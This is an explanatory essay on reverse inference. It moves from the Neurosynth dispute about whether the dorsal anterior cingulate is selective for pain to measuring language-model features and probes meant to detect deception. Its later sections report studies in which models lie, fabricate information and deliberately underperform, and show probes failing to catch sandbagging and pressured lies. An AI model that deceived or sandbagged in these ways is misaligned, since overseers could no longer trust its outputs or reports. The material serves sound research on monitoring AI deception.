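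Yarkoni thought that the weak sense was too easy to satisfy. Anyone could use it to show that the dACC is selective for fear by leaving pain out of the comparison. He proposed that a region is selective for a function if it has a robust association with that function and a negligible one with all readily available alternatives, provided the comparison includes the main candidates from the literature. The claim that the dACC is selective for pain fails this test. His definition doesn't specify how weak an association must be to count as negligible, and a likelihood ratio for each candidate would be more informative than classifying the region as selective or not.

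Yarkoni did accept that part of the dACC is preferentially associated with pain, which the 2011 Neurosynth paper had already reported. He also agreed that conflict and executive control are more closely associated with tissue above the dACC than many people had assumed.

#### Counting the studies by hand

Ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni and Poldrack, responded in a 2016 letter to the journal, *Pain in the ACC?*. They chose one of the seven points where pain had been significant and found 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They then classified the first 240 by topic, using titles and abstracts. Pain was the topic of 12% of these studies. Half were about cognition, 20% were about social or emotional processes, and 19% were about bodily matters, including pain and touch. The letter also cites recordings from individual neurons, which show that only a small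 minority of those in the dACC respond to pain.

Hand-coding avoids the problem that a word in an abstract may not be the study's topic. If the 240 studies were a random sample of the 647, the 12% would have a 95% interval of about 8% to 16%. But judging the region's selectivity also requires knowing how common pain studies are overall. If pain were the topic of 3.5% of all studies, as the frequency of the word suggests, activity at this point would multiply the odds of pain by nearly 4. That is moderate evidence by the convention Poldrack used, and more than the 2.3 he found for language in Broca's area. The letter and the original paper are therefore both compatible with a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise the probability of pain from 3.5% to about 12% and leave it unlikely.

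### Biases in the published record

Everyone in the dispute accepted that Neurosynth's terms are imperfect proxies for processes. Wager and colleagues note that "salience" has several meanings, and that some researchers call the dACC the anterior midcingulate cortex. Lieberman and Eisenberger add that Neurosynth treats decreases in activity the same as increases if both appear in a table. BrainMap's contributors can distinguish the two, but they still have to classify a comparison by its task and the process its authors say it involves.

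Researchers sometimes use a word in a paper because of the activation they found. In 2003 Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague scanned people who had been left out of a game, and interpreted activity near the dACC as a sign that social exclusion shares mechanisms with physical pain. Papers that draw this inference are likely to mention pain in their abstracts, even though nobody was physically hurt. Neurosynth then counts them as further evidence that pain activates the dACC, so an early reverse inference can add to the evidence used to support it.

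A few such papers can noticeably change the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 20 of the 80 active "pain" studies in the invented table had used the word only because of the activation. Moving them to the other group leaves 60 active studies out of 380 in the "pain" group and 500 out of 9,620 in the other. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.0 to 3.0, although the 20 papers make up 0.2% of the database. Researchers may also be more willing to report activity in a region where they expected to find it. Yarkoni considers this a legitimate concern that people overstate.

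He worries more that some processes are easier to produce in the scanner than others. A hot probe on the arm reliably causes pain, but a photograph may produce only a faint emotion. When he compared pain with almost any other term, pain was more strongly associated with activity across large parts of the brain, which he took as a sign that the database exaggerates pain's effects. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that ethics committees limit experimenters to mild pain, while conflict is easy to produce. Neither side had measured how strong the manipulations were, and a database of coordinates doesn't contain that information.

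Reducing a scan to its peaks also discards the size and extent of each activation and everything below the study's statistical threshold. Neurosynth counts a voxel with no nearby peak as inactive, even if the study was too small to detect anything there. If studies of one process tend to be smaller than studies of another, the first process will seem less closely tied to the region than it is.

The 10 mm spheres blur locations further. Wager and colleagues examined a point less than 13 mm from the one that Eisenberger and Lieberman labelled dACC in 2003. Eisenberger and Lieberman now accept that their point was in the supplementary motor area, just above the dACC. Spheres around the two points overlap, so a peak in the overlap counts towards both.

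Many people have an extra fold that extends the cingulate upwards, and Lieberman and Eisenberger estimated a 37% chance that activity in the disputed strip above the dACC comes from this fold. They had also found that the forward map for the term "dACC" peaks in the supplementary motor area, and suspected that researchers were mislabelling activity there as dACC. Yarkoni pointed out that this inference ignores base rates, since forward maps favour regions that are active in many kinds of study. The reverse map places the term within the dACC.

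### The decoder and later tools

Many researchers use Neurosynth through its decoder, which compares a whole brain map with the reverse map for every term. In a typical use, *Cortical morphological markers in children with autism* correlated a map of differences in cortical anatomy with the maps for about 3,300 terms and reported the ten functional terms with the highest positive correlations. Ranking thousands of correlations will nearly always produce ten such terms, even if none is a good match. A correlation between maps is also not a posterior probability or a likelihood ratio. Because the original scans measured anatomy rather than activity, the terms describe what other people were doing when those areas were active, and can't show which processes the children were engaged in.

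*NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* points out that earlier methods work only for concepts that are easy to define. NeuroQuery predicts the location of activity from a phrase or a longer description, using data on related words when a term is rare. This improves the estimate of where activity will appear given a topic, but doesn't by itself measure selectivity.

BACON, released in 2021, does address selectivity. It uses BrainMap data to calculate a Bayes factor at each voxel, which users can combine with their own prior. The Bayes factor still depends on what else the database contains, so a database with few pain experiments and many memory experiments will give different Bayes factors from one with the opposite mix.

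NiMARE is a Python package that includes several methods of combining studies, including Neurosynth's. Users can supply their own set of studies and change the prior from 0.5. Neurosynth Compose lets users select and annotate studies in a web browser before running an analysis, which restores some of the human judgement that Neurosynth had removed. The original Neurosynth website remains in use. *Multi-modal brain data exploration software for imaging transcriptomics*, a comparison of tools published in January 2026, describes the website's decoder as accepting maps from fMRI, PET and measurements of gene expression, provided that values below a threshold have not been removed.

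### Using a database and reporting the result

A researcher who wants to know what activity in a region is worth as evidence can proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the region first.** Take its coordinates from an atlas or from separate data, and check that they fall in the structure you mean.
2. **List the rivals.** Include every process that the literature has proposed for the region, and then search the whole database for others. Set a minimum number of studies per term. *Identification of Two Distinct Working Memory-Related Brain Networks in Healthy Young Adults* required at least 250 studies and a minimum area of significant voxels, which reduced 3,107 terms to 233.
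3. **Calculate a likelihood ratio for each candidate, with an interval.** If the tool gives only a probability $p$ with a prior of 0.5, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$. Check that the file doesn't contain z-scores, which can't be converted this way. The usual interval will be too narrow if some studies come from the same laboratory or use the same data.
4. **Read a sample of the papers behind the counts.** Correct the labels, and recalculate without papers whose only reason for mentioning the process was the activation itself.
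5. **Choose the prior from your own experiment.** The frequency of the term in the database is not a substitute. If the prior is uncertain, give the posterior for several values.
6. **Report enough for someone else to repeat the calculation.** State the database version, the coordinates, the radius and the counts.

For the invented voxel, the report might read: "Activity within 10 mm of this point was 4.0 times as frequent in studies using the term 'pain' as in other studies (80 of 400 compared with 480 of 9,600; 95% interval 3.2 to 5.0). With a prior of 0.1, the probability of pain given this activity is 0.31. The ratio for 'itch' is similar, so the activity does not distinguish pain from itch."

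## Measuring the selectivity of a feature in a language model

To measure how selective a feature is, a researcher can build a reference set of labeled texts instead of searching a literature database such as Neurosynth. Each label records whether the process of interest was engaged. The researcher runs the texts through the model and counts how often the feature fires under each label. This avoids the gaps and publication biases of a database, because every activation is available. But the result depends on which texts are chosen, who labels them, and what counts as firing.

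### Building the reference set

The choice of texts affects whether a feature fires at all, even before anyone attaches labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, in passages of 256 tokens. They recorded features from sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features each. In an average layer, 15% of the features never fired. That share was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoders, and 1% with short passages from a collection closer to the training data. A feature that never fires in one sample may therefore fire in longer passages or different ones.

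For a process such as deception, the reference set should contain transcripts in which the model itself deceived someone, since novels about liars only test whether the feature responds to the topic. It should also contain honest transcripts of similar subject, length and style, because otherwise the feature may separate the two groups by surface cues.

A researcher can read and label the transcripts, ask another model to label them, or instruct the model to lie in some conversations and not in others. Instructed lies are easy to label, but they may differ from lies that a model tells unprompted. With natural conversations, small labelling errors can greatly distort the measurement. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the labeller finds them all but also mislabels 1% of the honest ones. It then marks 1,099 transcripts as deceptive, 999 of which are honest. A feature that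 fires on 90% of truly deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones will fire on about 100 of the 1,099, so it will seem to detect only 9% of deception.

A feature has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher also has to decide what counts as firing on a whole transcript. The simplest rule is to count a transcript if the activation exceeds a threshold on any token, but longer transcripts give the feature more chances to fire by accident. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly triggering the feature, it will fire at least once in about 10% of 1,000-token transcripts. Averaging over tokens reduces this problem but can hide a brief, strong activation. The researcher can also count only the tokens of the model's own answer, which excludes activations on, for example, a user's question about lying.

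### From counts to a probability

Let $C$ mean that a transcript is deceptive and $A$ that the feature fires on it. The feature's sensitivity, or consistency, is $P(A \mid C)$, the share of deceptive transcripts on which it fires. Its false-positive rate is $P(A \mid \neg C)$, the share of honest transcripts on which it fires. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. As with a brain region, multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

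The table gives invented figures for one feature at three thresholds. The last two columns show the probability that a transcript is deceptive if the feature fires on it, first when half of all transcripts are deceptive and then when 1 in 1,000 is.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, half deceptive | Posterior, 1 in 1,000 deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
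| Above zero | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 83% | 0.5% |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% | 8% |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 99.8% | 29% |

At the medium threshold, a balanced test set with 1,000 transcripts of each kind gives 900 correct detections and 10 false alarms, so 99% of the transcripts that activate the feature are deceptive. If 100 of 100,000 ordinary conversations are deceptive, the feature activates on 90 of them and on 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 8% of the 1,089 conversations that activate it are deceptive. The likelihood ratio is 90 in both cases, but the prior odds of deception fall from 1:1 to 1:999.

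A probability of 8% is far too low to conclude that the model was deceptive in a particular conversation, but it can help in deciding which conversations to read. Someone who reads the 1,089 flagged transcripts, about 1% of the total, will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. If the feature is inactive, the probability of deception falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

When deception is rare, the posterior depends heavily on the false-positive rate, and a small test set gives only an imprecise estimate of that rate. Suppose the figure of 1% comes from one false alarm in 100 honest transcripts. The 95% interval for the rate is then roughly 0.025% to 5.4%, so with deception in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, the posterior could range from 2% to 78%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. Ten false alarms in 1,000 honest transcripts would narrow the posterior range to between 5% and 16%. A posterior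 of 50% with the same sensitivity would require a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, and showing that the rate is that low would take about 3,300 honest transcripts without a false alarm.

The high threshold gives the best posterior but misses 60% of the deceptive transcripts. Researchers should choose the threshold on one set of transcripts and measure the rates on another, because a threshold tuned to one set will perform better on that set than on others.

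### Significance and selectivity

Researchers also use a measure called d-prime ($d'$), which needs no threshold. It is the difference between the average activation in the two groups, divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_C - \mu_{\neg C}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_{\neg C}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of a group's activations. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, then $d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-positive rate})$ at any threshold, where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations from the mean. A sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% correspond to a $d'$ of 3.6. The assumption of bell-shaped distributions with equal spread fits ordinary neurons better than sparse autoencoder features, which are exactly zero on most tokens. For these features, it is safer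 to count activations above a threshold.

A related measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript has a higher activation than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is chance. Neither $d'$ nor the AUROC accounts for base rates. Under the bell-shaped assumption, a $d'$ of 3.6 gives an AUROC of 0.995, but the feature in the example is still usually wrong when it fires on ordinary conversations.

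A difference between two groups can also be highly significant but too small to be useful for reverse inference. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They retrained a model that processes text, images and sound so that units with similar responses lie close together on a two-dimensional sheet, somewhat as they do in the cortex. They then used localizers, which are fixed contrasts between two conditions, to look for groups of units. The localizer for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, compared questions about false beliefs with questions about outdated photographs. The language localizer compared sentences with lists of non-words. A third, for the "multiple demand" network that is active during many difficult tasks, compared arithmetic with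 questions about stories.

| Group of units | Number of units | $t$ | $d'$ | AUROC | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 622 | 28.1 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| Multiple demand | 586 | 34.9 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Theory of mind | 598 | 25.4 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.1 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report the units, $t$ and $d'$. They give no formula for $d'$, so the last two columns are calculated assuming the standard definition and bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. The likelihood ratio is for a response above the midpoint between the two averages.

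All three $t$ values are very large, with $p$ below 0.001. The $t$ value for theory of mind is nearly as high as the one for language, although the $d'$ for theory of mind is only about one ninth as large. If the theory-of-mind units respond above the midpoint, the probability that the question was about a false belief rises only from a prior of 0.5 to 0.53.

The two measures give such different results because they compare the difference with separate kinds of variation. The $t$ value depends on how consistent the difference is across units, and for a given consistency it grows with the square root of the number of units. With 598 units, it reaches 25.4 when the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of the difference across units. That can happen even if the difference is tiny compared with the variation across questions, which matters more to someone trying to infer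 the process from a single question. The test also treats the units as independent, but the training rewarded neighbouring units for responding alike.

In an appendix to the same paper, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested each unit separately across the questions. No theory-of-mind unit passed a threshold of $p < 0.001$ after correction for the number of tests, so they relaxed the threshold to 0.05 for this localizer alone. They acknowledge that the theory-of-mind units are less selective than the others.

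### How automatic descriptions are made and scored

Nobody can build a labelled reference set for each of several million features. Most features instead get a short description from another language model. Paulo and colleagues developed an openly available method that works as follows:

1. Run ten million tokens of text through the model and record when each feature fires.
2. Choose 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, that activate the feature. Mark the tokens on which it fires and note how strongly.
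3. Show the passages to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and ask for a concise description of what they have in common.
4. Give a model the description and 200 other passages, half of which activate the feature, and ask which ones do.

The fourth step is a test called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, particular tokens in each passage are marked, and the task is to judge whether the marks are in the right places. To cover the feature's whole range, the test uses ten activating passages from each tenth of its activations, ranked by strength. People's ratings of the descriptions correlated at 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores. The team estimated that describing a million features would cost about $200.

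Paulo and colleagues released descriptions for several autoencoders in collaboration with Neuronpedia, an online reference created by Lin and Bloom for exploring features. Someone who finds an active feature can look up its description there, but the description is only a hypothesis. It may be a poor one for features that depend on more than 32 tokens of context, which the team expected their method to handle badly. A deception feature could well need more context than that, because recognising a lie often depends on something much earlier in the conversation.

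A good detection score is also easy to misread, because the test measures how well the description predicts when the feature activates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used this kind of scoring, the descriptions had an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. Precision is the share of passages chosen using the description that activated the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that were chosen.

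Suppose, in line with these averages, that a model using the description picks 64 of 100 activating passages and 11 of 100 others. If the activating passages are a fair sample, a passage that activates the feature fits the description about 64% of the time, which is close to the figure reverse inference needs. The precision of 0.85, the share of picked passages that activate the feature, holds only because half the test passages activate it. Paulo and colleagues report that fewer than 1 passage in 10,000 of ordinary text activates a given feature. Even at 1 in 10,000, a million passages would include only 100 that activate the feature. The model would pick 64 of these and about 110,000 of the others, so only about 1 in 1,700 of the passages it picked would activate the feature. Some of those 110,000 would be the model's mistakes, but the rest would fit the description without activating the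 feature, because the description is too broad.

In this example the likelihood ratio is still about 14, so the feature's activation is good evidence that the passage fits the description, although its failure to activate is almost no evidence that the passage doesn't fit.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

The 2025 paper attributes its low recall to the descriptions being based on the passages that activated each feature most strongly, while the test included weaker activations. A label can also fail because of where the examples came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

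The team called this an interpretability illusion. They attributed it partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text datasets. If all of a neuron's top examples come from one dataset, a label based on them may fail on another. The team found the same effect for directions that combine many neurons, so switching from neurons to features doesn't automatically remove it.

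The top-activating examples also show the feature at its most selective. In the invented table, they would all come from above the high threshold, where the likelihood ratio is 400. If someone reads only those examples and then treats any activation above zero as a sign of deception, the likelihood ratio for that inference is only 4.9.

In later work on sparse autoencoders, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the examples that activated a feature most strongly were better at excluding passages that didn't activate it, but worse at recognising those that did, especially those that activated it weakly. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations improved the descriptions on average, though it sometimes made them too vague to be useful.

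Reading more activating examples can't reveal the cases where a feature should have fired and didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these cases without using descriptions of the features. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. People who were shown some of the new passages that failed to activate it rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for passages that did activate it. The failures therefore came mostly from the features rather than from badly written passages.

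Most features did well on this test, but of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. These figures are consistent with the 1 in 1,700 calculated above, because the new passages closely imitate known examples, while a description may cover a much wider range of text.

Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire where a more specific one does. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not fire on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature does. A general deception feature could miss a common kind of lie for the same reason, so it makes sense to measure groups of related features together.

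Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that no longer fired on their own examples after those examples were shortened. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from one large autoencoder. Features for rare processes that develop over a long conversation are the most likely to be missing, so the averages may not apply to them.

### Combining estimates from different models

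The scores in these papers are hard to combine. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys how researchers score descriptions. Some methods compare a feature's response to texts that fit the description with its response to texts that don't, which is close to measuring selectivity. But papers using these methods report different metrics, such as AUROC, purity or the difference in mean activation, and they use different models and source texts. The survey recommends a standard benchmark with agreed "gold" descriptions for a set of model components. This would make scores comparable, but a correct description of the texts that activate a feature still doesn't measure how much more likely the feature is to fire when the model is carrying out a particular process than when it isn't.

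Neurosynth can combine thousands of papers because they report brain locations in standard coordinates. Language models have no such shared coordinates. Feature number 4,012 in one autoencoder has no connection to number 4,012 in another, even if both were trained on the same layer of the same model.

A resource that pooled selectivity estimates would therefore have to standardise the tests. Contributors could run a common set of tasks, including some that engage rival processes. For deception, these might include honest mistakes, role-play and summaries of stories about liars. Contributors would deposit the labelled transcripts with the activations at each token, and record the exact model, layer and autoencoder. Other researchers could then choose a threshold, count true and false positives, and apply a base rate that suits their use. Each model's transcripts would need their own labels,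 since a prompt that leads one model to lie may lead another to refuse.

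## Reading a process from a whole pattern of activity

Activity in one brain region may be weak evidence for a process on its own but strong evidence when combined with activity in other regions. Suppose two regions become more active when a person is excited, and the first also becomes slightly more active when the person is in pain.

| Occasion | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
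| Calm, no pain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Calm, in pain | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Excited, no pain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Excited, in pain | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Unit 1 is a poor sign of pain because excitement changes its activity six times as much as pain does. Unit 2 doesn't respond to pain. But subtracting unit 2's activity from unit 1's removes the effect of excitement, so the difference identifies pain every time. Multiplying the two units' likelihood ratios would miss this, because it treats the units as independent and unit 2's ratio is 1.

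Neuroscientists call the search for such combinations multivariate pattern analysis, or decoding. Probes do the same job in language models.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier sorts patterns of activity into categories. The common linear kind multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the activities, $\mathbf{w}$ lists the weights, and $b$ sets the threshold. The pattern is assigned to one category if the score is above zero and to the other if it is below. In the example, weights of 1 and −1 with $b = -0.5$ would separate pain from its absence.

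An algorithm finds the weights from examples that researchers have labelled with the task or stimulus. Weiskopf describes one such algorithm, the support vector machine, which picks the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Many probes use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible.

A scan can contain tens of thousands of voxels, usually far more than the number of scans. With a weight for each voxel, an algorithm can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore freeze the weights after training and measure accuracy on examples they held back.

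The meaning of a classifier's accuracy depends on which data researchers hold back for testing. If they hold back some scans from each person, high accuracy shows only that the classifier works on people it was trained on. Holding back all the scans from some people tests whether it works on new people doing the same tasks, and holding back whole tasks tests whether it has learned anything more general. With text, a random split can put two passages from one conversation in both the training and test sets, so the probe may succeed by recognising the conversation.

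In a 2005 study that Weiskopf recounts, Kamitani and Tong trained a classifier on activity in the visual cortex while people looked at stripes tilted one way or the other. Then they superimposed the two sets of stripes and asked people to attend to one of them. The classifier identified the attended stripes nearly 80% of the time, although its training data included no trials in which people had to choose what to attend to.

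### Identifying tasks and measuring pain

Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson trained classifiers on some people's brain activity and used them to identify which of eight tasks another person was doing (*Decoding the Large-Scale Structure of Brain Function by Classifying Mental States*, 2009). The classifiers were right 80% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. If the errors were spread evenly over the other seven tasks, a classifier would name a given task 80% of the time when someone was doing it and about 3% of the time when they weren't. The likelihood ratio would be 28, far above the 2.3 that Poldrack found for language and Broca's area.

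The ratio of 28 applies only among those eight tasks. A classifier that must choose one of eight labels will give one of them even to someone who is daydreaming. The labels also name tasks rather than processes, and tasks differ in incidental ways, such as the movements people make to respond. Weiskopf points out that motor cortex can help a classifier just because these movements differ. He adds that dozens of regions in this study each supported 30% to 50% accuracy, and it is unlikely that all of them carry out the processes that define the tasks. A later paper, *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, describes networks trained on tens of thousands of brain maps to recognise the concepts under study in whole experiments left out of the training, not just in new people.

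In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) built a pattern of brain activity for physical pain and tested whether it could distinguish pain from specific other states. In their first study, 20 people felt warmth or painful heat on the forearm and rated each stimulus. The team selected voxels using Neurosynth and fitted weights to predict the ratings from activity in those voxels, holding back one person at a time. Multiplying a new scan by these weights gives one number, the signature response, and a response above a threshold counts as pain. The team then applied the pattern to three more groups. In the table below, specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

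| Study | Pain compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 people) | Warmth | 95% | 95% | 19 |
| 1 | Anticipating pain | 100% | 99% | 100 |
| 1 | Recalling pain | 95% | 94% | 16 |
| 2 (33 people) | Warmth | 93% | 93% | 13 |
| 3 (40 people) | Warmth | 85% | 78% | 3.9 |
| 3 | Photo of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 3.1 |
| 4 (21 people, before a painkiller) | Warmth | 90% | 81% | 4.7 |

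For each of the first four rows, the team used the threshold that gave the fewest errors on that row's data. For the last three, they kept the threshold from study 1, and the ratios fell to between 3 and 5. The change in threshold is probably only part of the reason for the drop, because studies 3 and 4 also averaged fewer trials per person. But the lower ratios are more realistic, because the team fixed the threshold in advance.

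The ex-partner comparison was the hardest test. Everyone in study 3 had recently been through a break-up and still felt rejected. Looking at a photo of their ex-partner activated many of the same regions as heat, and the two experiences caused similar distress. The signature response to the photo exceeded the pain threshold in 27% of cases. When the team instead compared two scans of the same person and labelled the one with the higher response as more painful, they were right 95% of the time. That method is less useful for diagnosis because it requires a second scan and always labels one of the two as more painful.

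Wager and colleagues also applied the weights within single regions, including the dorsal anterior cingulate, which was later at the centre of the dispute about selectivity for pain. Both heat and rejection activated these regions overall, but the pattern within each region separated heat from warmth and from rejection with an average accuracy of 78% in the two-scan test. These patterns did little better than chance at separating the ex-partner from a friend. A region can therefore fail Yarkoni's test of selectivity while a pattern within it is much more selective.

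In study 4, the opioid remifentanil reduced the signature response by 53%, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. The heat stayed the same, so the response can't be a simple measure of temperature. The response also rose somewhat with the intensity of painless warmth, so it isn't exclusive to pain. A later analysis of 165 people, *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation*, found that brain activity during pain in the skin or internal organs resembled the pain signature about 4 times as much as it resembled a separate pattern for rejection, and about 12 times as much as one for negative emotion. This is evidence of a consistent difference, but the match to the pain signature was still weak, with an average correlation of only 0.07.

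### Probes for deception

Language-model researchers have built similar detectors for lying. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of examples with identical model responses but different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learned to identify from the activations which instruction had preceded the response. On tests that included concealed insider trading, it reached an AUROC above 0.96, where chance is 0.5.

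In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this probe for the model Gemma 2 9B. They fed the model about 200 short factual statements as if it had written them, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just detect whether the statement ended truthfully. They then tested the probe on ten sets of the model's own responses.

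The average AUROC across the ten sets was 0.689. The next table converts several AUROCs into false-alarm rates, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread and a threshold low enough to catch 90% of deceptive responses.

| Test | AUROC | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to lie in a game | 0.984 | 4% | 23 |
| Model fabricating information | 0.842 | 45% | 2.0 |
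| Model deliberately underperforming | 0.518 | 89% | 1.0 |
| Model under pressure to deny facts it knows | 0.374 | 96% | 0.9 |

The probe works well when someone has told the model to lie, as in the probe's training data. It does no better than chance on deliberate underperformance, and for lies under pressure it tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones. The activations can still contain the information when the probe fails. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a new probe on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. By the same conversion, that is a false-positive rate of at most 1.4%.

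The wording of the instructions in the training pairs accounted for about 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer or facts. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the last test from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best instructions for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, but someone monitoring a model wouldn't know which kind of lie to expect. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, averaged only 0.721.

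*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar drop. Three of its five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two other sets combined was 0.722. In one of those sets, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the instructions differed. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on that set. In the other set, which involved role-play, the answers differed and no probe scored above 0.706.

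Better training data can repair some of this. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes trained on text in several styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles left out of training. This is good evidence that narrow training caused much of the fragility to changes in style. But a new kind of lie is a bigger change than a new style, and results from Natarajan and colleagues suggest that a probe needs training examples of roughly the kind of lie it is meant to detect.

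### Does decoding solve the problem of reverse inference?

In two 2017 papers, Del Pinal and Nathan argued that decoding avoids the usual weakness of reverse inference. A classifier learns the link between activity and process within the experiment by comparing patterns directly, so it doesn't rely on other studies or require each process to have its own region.

Weiskopf thinks this argument depends on a false principle, namely that two tasks involve different cognitive processes if a classifier can distinguish their patterns. Classifiers use any difference that helps, including differences in movement or noise. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions a study that could decode reinforcement, the effect of winning or losing, from 30% of all voxels. Reinforcement is unlikely to be the function of so much of the brain.

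The weights don't show where the process happens either. In the two-unit example, unit 2 has nothing to do with pain but gets a weight as large as unit 1's. If unit 2 responded half as strongly to excitement, its weight would have to be twice as large to cancel the effect. Weiskopf takes this point from Haufe and colleagues, who described a case where a region with no information gets twice the weight of the informative one.

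Weights can also change from one training run to the next. In a study that Weiskopf cites, settings that gave an accuracy of about 72% produced weight maps that had a correlation of 0 with each other. Settings that raised the correlation to 0.5 lowered the accuracy to 50%. A classifier can also use a consequence of a process as readily as a cause.

Patterns can have several functions too. Knops and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier on parietal activity during eye movements to the left or right, then applied it to people doing arithmetic. It labelled 61% of additions and 51% of subtractions as rightward movements. They concluded that the region contributes to both activities. As Weiskopf points out, the pattern could then indicate an eye movement, some part of addition, or an operation common to both, so the original problem of reverse inference remains.

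Some neuroscientists would reply that prediction is a worthwhile goal in itself. Yarkoni and Westfall, whom Weiskopf quotes, urge psychologists to set aside their preoccupation with causal mechanisms at least some of the time. Bzdok and Ioannidis describe an investigator who tests a model on independent data without necessarily worrying about how it works. Nathan and Del Pinal themselves say that researchers should use reverse inference to work out which processes a task is likely to engage, and leave aside how the brain implements them.

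This reply answers much of Weiskopf's criticism. A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is in pain needs a reliable sign, whether or not the classifier's weights fall on the regions that produce pain. Weiskopf accepts that classifiers are very useful for predictive inference, but he rightly objects to treating their success as evidence about function.

But his point about incidental cues also matters for prediction. A classifier that relies on a cue works only as long as the cue accompanies the process, and accuracy on held-out data from the same experiment can't show whether it relies on one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports two probes for whether a statement is true that were both perfect on held-out examples in which the model had followed its instructions. When both were tested on the same trials outside those conditions, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the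 other 0.080. So even someone who cares only about prediction has to test a classifier in the situations where they plan to use it.

### Information that is present and information that is used

A classifier may decode information that plays no part in what the brain or the model does. In *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) used reaction times to look for signs that the brain uses the decoded information. They had brain scans of two groups of 15 people looking at pictures of objects. For each small cluster of voxels, they trained a classifier to separate animate from inanimate objects and measured how far each picture's pattern lay from the classifier's boundary.

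A pattern far from the boundary is easy for the classifier to label. If the brain uses the same information to decide whether something is animate, people should be faster to classify the pictures that evoke such patterns. The team timed 50 other people online as they sorted the same pictures, and checked whether reaction times were shorter for pictures whose patterns were farther from the boundary.

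| Distinction | Voxels where the classifier succeeded | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first group | 11,745 | 6,410 |
| Animate or inanimate, second group | 8,824 | 2,015 |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 |

The right-hand column gives the number of voxels where the relationship held for animate objects (first two rows) or faces (third row). The relationship did not hold anywhere for inanimate objects or bodies. Animacy could be decoded along the whole visual pathway on the underside of the brain, but the link with behaviour was strongest towards the front of that pathway.

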